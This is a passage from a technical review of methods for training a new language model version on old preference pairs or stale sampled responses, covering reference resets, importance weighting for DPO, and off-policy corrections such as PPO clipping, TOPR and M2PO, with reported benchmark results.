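This is the policy the company would get by training once on the average of all m reward models, with a KL penalty of β/m. Two reward models trained on the same pairs in different random orders make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging the models cancels some of the mistakes they don't share. Ackermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on several reward models improved the policy. Retraining with equal weights might therefore produce the same gain.

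According to the theory of importance weighting, retraining as often as possible should work best, but retraining after every 100,000 sampled responses worked better than after every 50,000, 25,000 or 10,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the newly reset value network misdirects the first updates of each round.

The evidence for reweighting is that the full method did better than either partial version and beat ordinary training in all six combinations of task and model. The toy problem also shows that full weights can correct a reward model when the policies are simple enough. For language models, the paper reports the policies' win rates and scores. It does not report a direct test, which would compare the accuracy of weighted and unweighted reward models on the current policy's responses.

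### Moving the reference without retraining

In a follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied the change that had produced most of the improvement. They kept the original reward model and reset the KL reference to the current policy every 200 steps. They used the same summarization task and judge but a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each method.

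| Starting model | Fixed reference | Reference reset |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, this is higher than the 73.6% that OCRM reached with two reweighted reward models. A gain as large as OCRM's is therefore possible without reweighting, though the comparison doesn't prove that resets alone are better, because the tuning and the algorithm differ.

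No fixed penalty matched the gain from resets, and lowering the penalty from round to round recovered only part of it. The formula above doesn't explain this, because with a single reward model it reduces to one round of training with a weaker penalty, β/m. Policies trained with and without resets got similar scores from the reward model, but the judge rated the ones trained with resets much higher. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the final policy can depend on how it was trained.

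The explanation in the follow-up is that long rounds of training lead the policy to regions where the reward model's score is flat, so small changes to the policy barely affect it. A sharp peak is suspicious because if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues had the judge label the current policy's responses during training and measured the reward model's loss on them. After each reset, the score rose quickly and leveled off, after which the loss fell. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model ranked more accurately. OCRM does the opposite and adapts the reward model to the policy.

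They prove a version of this argument for policies whose outputs are continuous and normally distributed, but text is neither. The proof doesn't rule out regions where the score is flat but wrong. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets did not consistently improve on an ordinary penalty. The win rate was higher with resets for one size of Qwen 2.5 (17.4% compared with 16.9%) but lower for the other two (27.1% compared with 27.6%, and 49.2% compared with 52.8%).

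A more direct way to favor flat regions is to replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient. The policy then maximises

average score − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average score, ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ the strength of the penalty. This gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on AlpacaFarm, the best of the methods tested at each size.

The follow-up did not test reweighted reward models, so there is still no control with equal weights. A company that wants to keep using its old pairs has good reason to try moving the reference first, because that requires neither version 1's probabilities nor a new reward model, though it may take many more training steps.

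### Adapting the reward model with unlabeled responses

Other fixes use responses that version 3 can easily generate. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes DIAL, which keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiment, the policy's true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on a separate evaluation set.

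Reward Learning on Policy (RLP) goes further by generating new preference pairs. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then have the policy generate ten responses to each instruction and group those with the same meaning. If the largest group is large enough, they take its highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a random response from another group as the rejected one. They add these synthetic pairs to the human ones, retrain the reward model and train a new policy from the original starting point.

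The method assumes that the most common answer is the best. If seven of ten responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia and three name Canberra, the synthetic pair favors the wrong answer, and the reward model learns the policy's mistake. Ten responses to a request for a poem, for example, will rarely share a meaning, so the method mostly skips such requests, although an old reward model may need the most improvement on judgments of taste.

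A second variant trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same instruction have in common, without making synthetic pairs. The aim is to make the reward model less sensitive to superficial features of the new policy's text.

Unlike OCRM, RLP has been tested with human labels. Lang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B models on human preferences for 10,000 instructions and had people compare their responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. People preferred the policy trained with synthetic pairs 57.4% of the time and the policy from the second variant 56.5%, compared with 55.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 805 instructions, so if people judged all of them, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The figure for ordinary reinforcement learning also came from an earlier study, which may have used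 different judges. The 2.3-point improvement from synthetic pairs is therefore too small to be convincing.

Ackermann's team compared OCRM with their own implementation of the synthetic-pair variant. On summaries, the variant did worse than ordinary training, scoring 57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B and 72.8% against 80.5% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The Pythia results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. On chat, the variant did slightly better than ordinary training for Pythia and worse for Qwen.

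## Training a new model directly on old preference pairs

The company can also leave out the reward model and train version 3 on its 10,000 old pairs with DPO. With h(y) short for log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(β [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]). Version 1's probabilities appear in it only if version 1 is the reference policy. Otherwise version 1 matters only because it wrote the pairs over which the company averages the loss:

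average loss = Σ π₀(a | x) π₀(b | x) · (expected loss on the pair a, b)

The company can therefore compute the loss on any pairs, even if it no longer has the model that wrote them. For each pair, the loss is lowest when β [h(a) − h(b)] equals the true difference in score. A real policy, like a misspecified reward model, can't reach that value on every pair, and it fits best on the kinds of response that version 1 wrote most often.

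### Probability on responses that nobody judged

The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if every old pair compares A with B, a policy that gives A 35%, B 60% and C 5% has the same loss as one that gives A 3.5%, B 6% and C 90.5%. People like C in this example, but the loss would be the same if C were gibberish.

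Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why training can drift in this direction. Write ρ for h(chosen) − h(rejected). While βρ is small, the average loss is approximately

0.69 − (β/2) · average of ρ + (β²/8) · average of ρ²

The second term pushes the chosen response above the rejected one, and the third restrains the policy. If the pairs came from the current policy, the third term would have the same effect as a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy. On pairs from the reference policy, its gradient has an extra part that lowers the probability of both responses. This part grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and the probability it removes goes to responses outside the data.

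Several teams observed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Whether this is a fault depends on which responses become more likely instead. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of 150, 300 and 450 words, each with a probability of one third. The old pairs compare only the first two, and people prefer the 300-word answer. Suppose also that the model can change the answers' relative log-probabilities only by a fixed amount per word. If training raises the log-odds of 300 words over 150 words by 2, the three probabilities become 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The chosen answer has lost most of its probability to one that nobody judged, which is an improvement if people like 450 words even better but a mistake if they like 300 words best.

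### What the old pairs have to cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out what the pairs must contain for training to succeed. Training succeeds if the new model comes close to the highest possible value of the RLHF objective, calculated with people's true scores instead of a reward model's. They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the pairs.

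DPO needs what they call global coverage. There must be a number C such that no policy whatsoever makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. A policy could always give the same response, so C has to be at least 1 divided by the reference's probability of its least likely response. For the 200-token response with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, that is already more than 10¹⁹. The guarantee for DPO is

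shortfall ≤ constant · C · √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the policy's implicit reward on the reference's responses. With a C of this size, the bound allows almost any result.

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose the reference model produces only two of three possible responses, and the implicit reward is too low by δ for both. The policy then gives each of them exp(−δ/β) times its correct probability, and the third response receives the rest. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to the third response, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. Because the reference model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

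The divergence is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. If the reference gave the third response a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the misplaced 9.5% would add about 4 nats to the divergence, a penalty of 0.4 points. For a real model, the greater danger is that the third response may be bad, since no one has judged it.

RLHF needs less coverage, even with a reward model trained on the same pairs. Its optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the RLHF objective. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference can raise the score by at most 2R, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. The reference then has to cover only policies within that limit, so the bound can use a smaller C than the global one.

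The difference arises because RLHF computes the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current policy, whereas DPO uses only the stored ones. Sampling takes computing time but no new judgments. Even the smaller C can be enormous. Song and colleagues note that if a policy is within K nats of the reference, a response it gives with probability p can be up to about exp(K/p) times as likely as it was under the reference. At 20 nats and p = 0.5, that is more than 10¹⁷. The theory gives a reason to prefer RLHF, but it doesn't show that the company's 10,000 pairs are enough.

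Their method, HyPO, trains on the old pairs as DPO does but adds the missing penalty on KL divergence, which it estimates from fresh, unjudged responses. The first test used a public dataset of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the final judge. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning still had higher win rates, but it needs a reward model and a value network.

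### Three ways to weight the pairs

The company could instead keep DPO and multiply each pair's loss by a weight, so that some pairs count more than others. Three methods do this, but with different aims.

| Method | Weight of a pair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| WPO | ŵ(chosen) · ŵ(rejected), where ŵ is based on the new policy's token probabilities | Only the model in training |
| IS-DPO | π(chosen) π(rejected) / [π_ref(chosen) π_ref(rejected)], up to a cap | The model in training and the reference |
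| IW-DPO | How common such a record is under the new conditions, divided by how common it was under the old ones | A small set of pairs judged under the new conditions |

#### WPO

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each stored pair by π(chosen) · π(rejected), where π is the current policy. It uses this product because, if we sampled pairs endlessly from the current policy and kept only those in the old dataset, with their stored labels, each stored pair would appear in proportion to it.

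The argument leaves out the fact that version 1 wrote the responses, so the dataset contains more of the kinds of response that version 1 often wrote. In the example with A, B and C, weighting by the new policy's probability alone makes the old responses represent a policy that gives A 58%, B 31% and C 10%, whereas the new policy gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weighting is a true correction only if the old policy produced every response equally often.

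In practice the weights are much milder, because Zhou's team takes a geometric mean over the tokens:

ŵ(y) = geometric mean of π(token) / Σ π(v)², where the sum runs over all possible tokens v

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. Dividing by it keeps a response from losing weight just because the model is uncertain how to respond to the prompt. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.68, so the likely token contributes 1.18 and the unlikely one 0.29.

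The main test used 63,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. Averaged over five runs, Mistral 7B's win rate was 20.6% with DPO and 24.4% with WPO, while Llama 3 8B's was 28.2% with DPO and 33.8% with WPO. When WPO was used without the denominator, Mistral's win rate was only 22.0%.

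Changing the data had a larger effect. Plain DPO reached 37.9% when the pairs were drawn from Mistral's own responses and one GPT-4 Turbo response, with new labels from GPT-4 Turbo. Part of that gain may come from the stronger model's answers and labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not close the gap with newly sampled data.

Weighting each pair by its rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone was mostly worse than plain DPO. Learning to avoid mistakes the model would actually make seems to matter more than having good examples that resemble its own writing.

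#### Importance-sampled direct alignment

Nguyen and colleagues use a ratio instead, and their version for DPO is called IS-DPO. Without the cap, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the current policy's own pairs, provided that the reference policy wrote the responses in the old pairs. If another model wrote them, the denominator is wrong because it uses the reference policy's probabilities. Training starts from the reference policy, so every weight starts at 1, even if the stored responses are very unlike the new model's.

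The weights mainly limit how far the policy moves from the reference. As the policy moves, many stored responses become less likely, so their weights shrink and the pairs stop affecting the model. Nguyen's team observed that the average ratio fell during training. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), the policy stopped at about 30 nats from the reference, while most competing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse.

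The best cap in their tests was about 2.7. At 30 nats, the uncapped weights of responses typical of the new policy would be around 10¹³, so the capped loss is far from an unbiased estimate. It still worked modestly well. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO, but that difference is well within the sampling error for 805 instructions. Another method, which penalizes divergence more strongly, reached 6.9%.

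#### IW-DPO

Neither WPO nor IS-DPO takes account of changes in users or judges. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, compare whole records, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label. The weight is

w = p_new(prompt, responses, label) / p_old(prompt, responses, label)

Nobody knows these two probabilities, so the method estimates their ratio using a small set of pairs that people judged under the new conditions. It represents each old and new pair by the model's DPO loss on that pair. If losses near 0.6 are twice as common among the new pairs as among the old ones, old pairs with that loss get a weight of about 2. A second variant instead compares the implicit rewards of the two responses, which separates useful pairs from irrelevant ones more clearly.

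Lodkaew and colleagues simulated three shifts between training and test data. In the first, the training data contained helpful answers, some harmful and some harmless, but the test used only harmless ones. In the second, training mixed science with science fiction, and the test covered science. In the third, training mixed preference labels from American and Indian culture, and the test used only Indian ones. Overall, the win rate was about 4% higher than with ordinary DPO. The gain was smaller in the cultural test, where the labels themselves had changed, and results got worse as the shift grew more severe.

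The method requires that some of the old records already fit the new conditions, as they did in all three tests. If a fifth of the company's pairs follow its new labeling standard, the ideal weights would be 5 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, leaving 2,000 useful judgments. If none do, the method has no suitable pairs to weight more heavily. It can also assign the wrong weights, because two pairs with the same loss get the same weight even if only one reflects the new standard.

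### Whether new pairs beat old ones

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that sampling new responses during training worked better than using stored pairs. According to Song and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found this repeatedly and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. Tang's team also tested whether poor coverage or low quality in the old data explained the difference, but neither explained it convincingly. Tajwar and colleagues recommended combining sampling from the current policy with a loss like DPO's.

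Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer an explanation. Each round of training on new pairs moves the policy closer to its target, so the next round's responses are more informative. Let C now measure how poorly policies at up to the starting distance from the target cover it, and R how far its parameters may lie from the start. To get within a distance e of the target, leaving out constants and minor factors, the two approaches need

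old pairs only: C / e²

new pairs each round: the larger of R² / e² and C · log(R / e)

With C = 1,000, R = 3.5 and e = 0.1, this means 100,000 old pairs, compared with about 3,600 pairs sampled over several rounds. The first round still needs about C judgments, which old pairs could supply if their coverage is good enough. The figure for old pairs is a worst case, and the proof assumes a simple class of policies, preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly and a judge who labels every new batch by the same standard.

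In Song's comparison, RLHF requires only new responses, but Kim's result requires new labels for the new pairs. A company could use a reward model to label them, at the risk of passing on its errors. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) did this with Gemma 2B, and performance improved over successive rounds whether the labels came from a separate reward model or the implicit one from DPO.

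#### The answer depends on the model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that new pairs can be worse than old ones. They trained five models for up to two rounds on UltraFeedback's responses ("old") or on each model's own ("new"). Both sets used the same prompts, and the same preference model, PairRM, labeled them. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

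| Model | Start | Old | New | Old, then old | Old, then new | New, then old | New, then new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

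Llama 3 gained about three times as much from its own responses as from the old ones. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the old ones at first, but once it had trained on them, its own responses helped far more. The other three models did slightly better on old pairs throughout, but many of these differences are too small to rely on.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and more from a varied set written by other models. A stronger model benefits more from high-quality responses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise states that new preference pairs can only expose what the model already produces.

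Sun's team also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama 3, to separate the effect of response quality from the effect of Zephyr having written the responses itself. After a first round of training on the old pairs, training on Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses and 3.0 for more of the old pairs. Much of the advantage of new pairs in this case could therefore come from better responses, regardless of which model wrote them.

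*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, instead attributes the advantage to the model having written the responses itself. Training EuroLLM-9B on pairs from another model, aya-3B, gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing, whereas training on its own pairs helped in 10 of 14 settings. But aya-3B is much smaller, and if its responses were weaker, their quality could explain part of this result too.

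Sun's team proposes a test for choosing between old and new pairs. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's current responses with the stored ones. If the model's responses win more than half the time, the rule is to train on new pairs, and otherwise on old ones. Before training, Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's win rate rose to 66% after a round of training on the old pairs. The rule picked the better option in 14 of 15 cases across all the models and starting points in the table, failing only for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses.

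UltraFeedback favors old pairs because models as strong as GPT-4 wrote some of its responses. The company's old pairs come from version 1, which is probably worse than version 3. If people prefer version 3's responses most of the time, this evidence supports collecting new pairs. However, no humans labeled or judged anything in Sun's experiments, and the company would have to weigh the improvement against the price of human judgments.

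### Deciding prompt by prompt

A company that can afford some new judgments doesn't have to replace every old pair. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, decide for each prompt whether to sample again. Their method, MetaAPO, works as follows:

1. Compute log σ(βρ), the negative of the DPO loss, for the old pair. A low score means that the current model disagrees with the recorded preference.
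2. Convert the score into a weight w between 0 and 1 with a small neural network.
3. With probability 1 − w, generate eight new responses and let a reward model choose a preferred and a rejected one.
4. Train on the resampled prompts, with weight w on the old pair and 1 − w on the new one.

Every few steps, the method also updates the small network. It lowers w for scores where the model agrees more with the new pairs than with the old ones, and raises w where the model agrees less.

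The old data were again UltraFeedback pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on the old pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 25.2% against GPT-4o. DPO with new pairs for every prompt reached 40.0%, and MetaAPO, which resampled for 58% of prompts, reached 43.2%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the three win rates were 36.8%, 46.6% and 47.7%.

Part of the improvement comes from choosing which prompts to resample. Resampling a random half of them gave a win rate of 38.5%. Using a fixed cutoff on the score, which resampled 53%, gave 42.9%, so the neural network added almost nothing to a much simpler rule on this measure. The cutoff fell further behind on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, where it reached 40.7% and MetaAPO reached 43.9%. The way the method weighted old and new pairs mattered more, since giving both equal weight lowered the win rate to 37.7%.

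The company can compute the score without new judgments, so it could use the score to decide which prompts to send to people. At the rate in the Llama test, it would need new judgments on about 5,800 of its 10,000 prompts. A low score doesn't show why the model disagrees with the old label. Version 3 may have a fault, the original judge may have made a mistake, or the company's standards may have changed. Yang's team used reward models to label the new pairs, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

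## Reinforcement learning on stored responses from earlier versions

Reinforcement learning can also train version 3 on stored responses that already have scores, without generating new ones. Most research on this aims to save time rather than human judgments. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), generating responses takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Many systems therefore use one copy of the model to generate responses while another trains. The responses used for training then come from an earlier checkpoint of the same run, between one and a few hundred updates old.

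### The update

The simplest method, REINFORCE, takes a response y that the current policy π has just written and moves the model's parameters in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. The advantage A is the response's score minus a baseline, such as the average score. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58.

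The company could treat each preference pair as a group of two responses. The preferred response would then get +1 and the other −1, however close they were in quality, so the slightly weaker of two excellent answers would count as a failure.

When version 1 wrote the responses, the average update reflects what version 1 tends to write. Multiplying each update by the importance weight corrects this, but as in evaluation, the weights become more extreme as responses get longer. The methods below differ mainly in how they limit the weights.

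### The PPO ratio and clip

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several passes over the same responses before generating new ones. Their method, PPO, computes a ratio r for each token, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

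With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function limits the probability ratio r to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.40. If the response has a positive advantage, the token stops affecting training once its probability rises above 0.48, because the objective is flat beyond that point. If the advantage is negative, the token stops having an effect once its probability falls below 0.32. Clipping doesn't prevent training from correcting a change in the wrong direction. For example, if the token's probability has risen to 0.80 in a response with a negative advantage, r is 2 and training still pushes the probability down, twice as strongly as when r is 1.

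PPO normally starts from the policy that wrote the responses, so every ratio starts at 1. If the company trains version 3 on version 1's responses, a token with probability 0.40 under version 1 and 0.60 under version 3 starts with a ratio of 1.5. A high score for the response can't raise that token's probability further. The more the versions differ, the more of the old data has no effect.

Clipping works well over short gaps. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and spread each batch of responses over 32 successive updates. With clipped ratios, accuracy was 52–54%, about the same as the 52.6% from fresh responses. Accuracy was 48–49% with no correction for the gap and 46–48% with unclipped ratios, so a few extreme ratios did at least as much harm as not correcting.

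### One ratio per token or one per response

PPO and GRPO use only the current token's ratio, with the bias described earlier. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, compare this with three alternatives. For a response of three tokens with ratios of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.5, the four methods give these weights:

| Ratio | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
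|---|---|---|---|
| Current token (PPO, GRPO) | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| Product up to the current token (CTPO) | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Product over the whole response | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Geometric mean over the response (GSPO) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSPO. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the argument for it, which is that the correction should apply to the whole response because the score does. But GSPO uses the length-averaged weight described earlier (a geometric mean), which corrects very little in long responses.

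Zhang's team proposes using the product up to the current token. They prove that this gives an unbiased update with less variance than the full product, provided that each token's advantage depends only on the text so far. In practice, they give every token the score of the finished response, and with that score only the full product gives an unbiased update. The method still had the best average accuracy on mathematics problems for models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, ahead of GRPO and GSPO.

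### Bad answers that the model no longer gives

Suppose version 1 gave a certain bad answer 5% of the time, and training has already reduced this to 0.1%. A fresh sample of 10,000 responses would contain the answer about 10 times, so there would be little pressure to reduce it further. But 10,000 stored responses from version 1 contain it about 500 times, however rare it has since become. Training on each copy pushes the answer's log-probability down, and halving its probability from 0.1% to 0.05% counts as much as halving it from 10% to 5%.

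Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that the objective therefore has no maximum. With scores of +1 and −1 and no weights, training on stored responses maximises

average of log π over good responses − average of log π over bad responses

with each average weighted by how common such responses are. The first part can't exceed zero, but the second can grow forever as the probability of a single bad answer approaches zero. All responses share the same parameters, so pushing one answer down without limit eventually damages the others.

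The team tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and the team trained it on those answers in a single pass. Unweighted REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but by the end most of the model's output was degenerate and lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer.

Importance weights solve this problem because the weight of the bad answer falls with its probability, here to 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. Truncating the weights at 1 also prevents very large updates. But a good answer that has become just as rare gets the same weight of 0.02, so the model is slow to relearn it. Le Roux's method, TOPR, therefore truncates the weights of bad answers and gives all good answers a weight of 1. The table shows the weights of an answer that has become 50 times rarer and one that has become 10 times more common.

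| Method | Good, rarer | Bad, rarer | Good, more common | Bad, more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answers only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full importance weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| Truncated weights | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

TOPR accepts a biased update in exchange for stability. It imitates good answers in proportion to how often the old policy produced them. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the weight on bad answers must be able to fall to zero, because any higher minimum makes the objective unbounded.

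In the GSM8K test, TOPR did better than PPO, DPO and training on good answers alone. Training with full importance weights did as well as TOPR under the default limit on the size of each update. When the team loosened that limit and used data with 60% wrong answers, the model trained with full weights produced bad reasoning 31% of the time, up from 12% before training, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

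Accuracy was highest when good answers made up 10–20% of the total weight. A developer can adjust this share by changing the baseline subtracted from each score, which doesn't affect the average update on fresh responses but does on stored ones. If half the responses score +1 and half −1, subtracting 0.7 leaves advantages of 0.3 and −1.7, so good answers carry 15% of the weight. Copying this setting for preference pairs would be risky, because many of the "bad" responses in those pairs are good answers that lost narrowly.

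*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also traces GRPO's failure on old data to responses with negative advantages. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, deals with them without the old policy's probabilities, which a company may have lost. He multiplies each update by

σ(A × −log π)

where π is the current policy's probability of the action. For an action with a probability of 0.001, this factor is 0.999 if the advantage is 1 and 0.001 if it is −1. Unexpected successes keep their effect and unexpected failures lose theirs. In a test on classifying handwritten digits with data 1,000 updates old, the error rate was about 2%, compared with 8% for exact importance weights and 90% for no correction. The other tests were similarly small, so it is unclear how well the method works for a large language model.

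### M2PO

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the most extensive test of training on old responses in *Prosperity before Collapse*. They trained models on responses at least 256 updates old and found that PPO's clip was discarding useful data. For a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens in old responses and 0.05% in fresh ones. These few tokens matter because they are mostly ones where the model was uncertain what to write next, including words like "First", "Thus" and "verify" that begin a step of reasoning. Without the clip, training on old responses went better at first, sometimes as well as training on fresh ones, but later collapsed.

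Their method, M2PO, limits the average change across a batch instead of the change in each token:

M₂ = average of (log r)² over the tokens

If M₂ is above 0.04, the method drops the token that adds most to it, and repeats this until M₂ is low enough. The calculation includes only tokens that PPO might clip, which are those with r above 1 in good responses or below 1 in bad ones. For example, if 988 of 1,000 such tokens in good responses have a log ratio of 0.05 and the other 12 have a log ratio of 2, meaning that they have become 7.4 times as likely, M₂ is 0.050. M2PO then drops three of the 12 outliers and learns from the other nine, whereas PPO would ignore all 12.

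This limit is far too loose for evaluation. If M₂ is 0.04 and the changes are independent, the log weight of a 300-token response has a variance of about 12, and the KL divergence is 6 nats. By the earlier formula, 10,000 single judgments would be worth less than one fresh judgment. M2PO avoids such weights by never multiplying the ratios together. This biases its updates, but an update only has to improve the model and doesn't need to measure its value.

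In the experiments, the current model wrote responses to mathematics problems, and the trainer used each response once, 256 to 259 updates later. The first 256 updates used responses from the starting model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, old | GSPO, old | M2PO, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
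| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | – | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

With old responses, M2PO did at least as well as GRPO with fresh ones for five of the six models, and came within half a point for the sixth. However, M2PO may also be better than GRPO on fresh responses, in which case this comparison understates how much using old ones reduces performance. The scores are also from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same eight benchmarks. TOPR and three other methods became unstable early in a test on the Llama model, though their developers had not designed them for such old data.

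Later comparisons are less favorable to M2PO. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that M2PO reached 38.8% on mathematics problems, compared with 41.1% for training on fresh responses. When the model could also run code, M2PO reached 39.1% and training on fresh responses reached 45.1%. The same asynchronous training without M2PO did worse, reaching 36.3% without code execution and 29.2% with it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a method that beat M2PO by 1.4 points on older data.

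### A correction that never acted

Some training software can recompute the "old" probabilities with the current model at the start of each update, instead of using the recorded ones. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the two models in the ratio are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) found that his PPO runs had not been correcting for the difference between the model that wrote the responses and the model in training. He was comparing PPO with his new method, SAN, which doesn't need the older model's probabilities. In one setting, the model that wrote the responses was up to 95 updates behind the one in training. PPO's accuracy on GSM8K ended at 10–28% over three runs, while a variant of SAN ended at 75–77%. But PPO clipped no tokens at any update, even though the two models had moved 7 to 9 nats apart per token,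 which showed that the correction was missing. Truncated weights based on the recorded probabilities reached 76–79%, so SAN's advantage disappeared.

A company that loads version 1's responses into such software would have the same problem. The software would treat the responses as if version 3 had generated them, and the company could mistake a clipped share of zero for evidence that the two versions agree. Using the recorded probabilities avoids this, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores them with each response.

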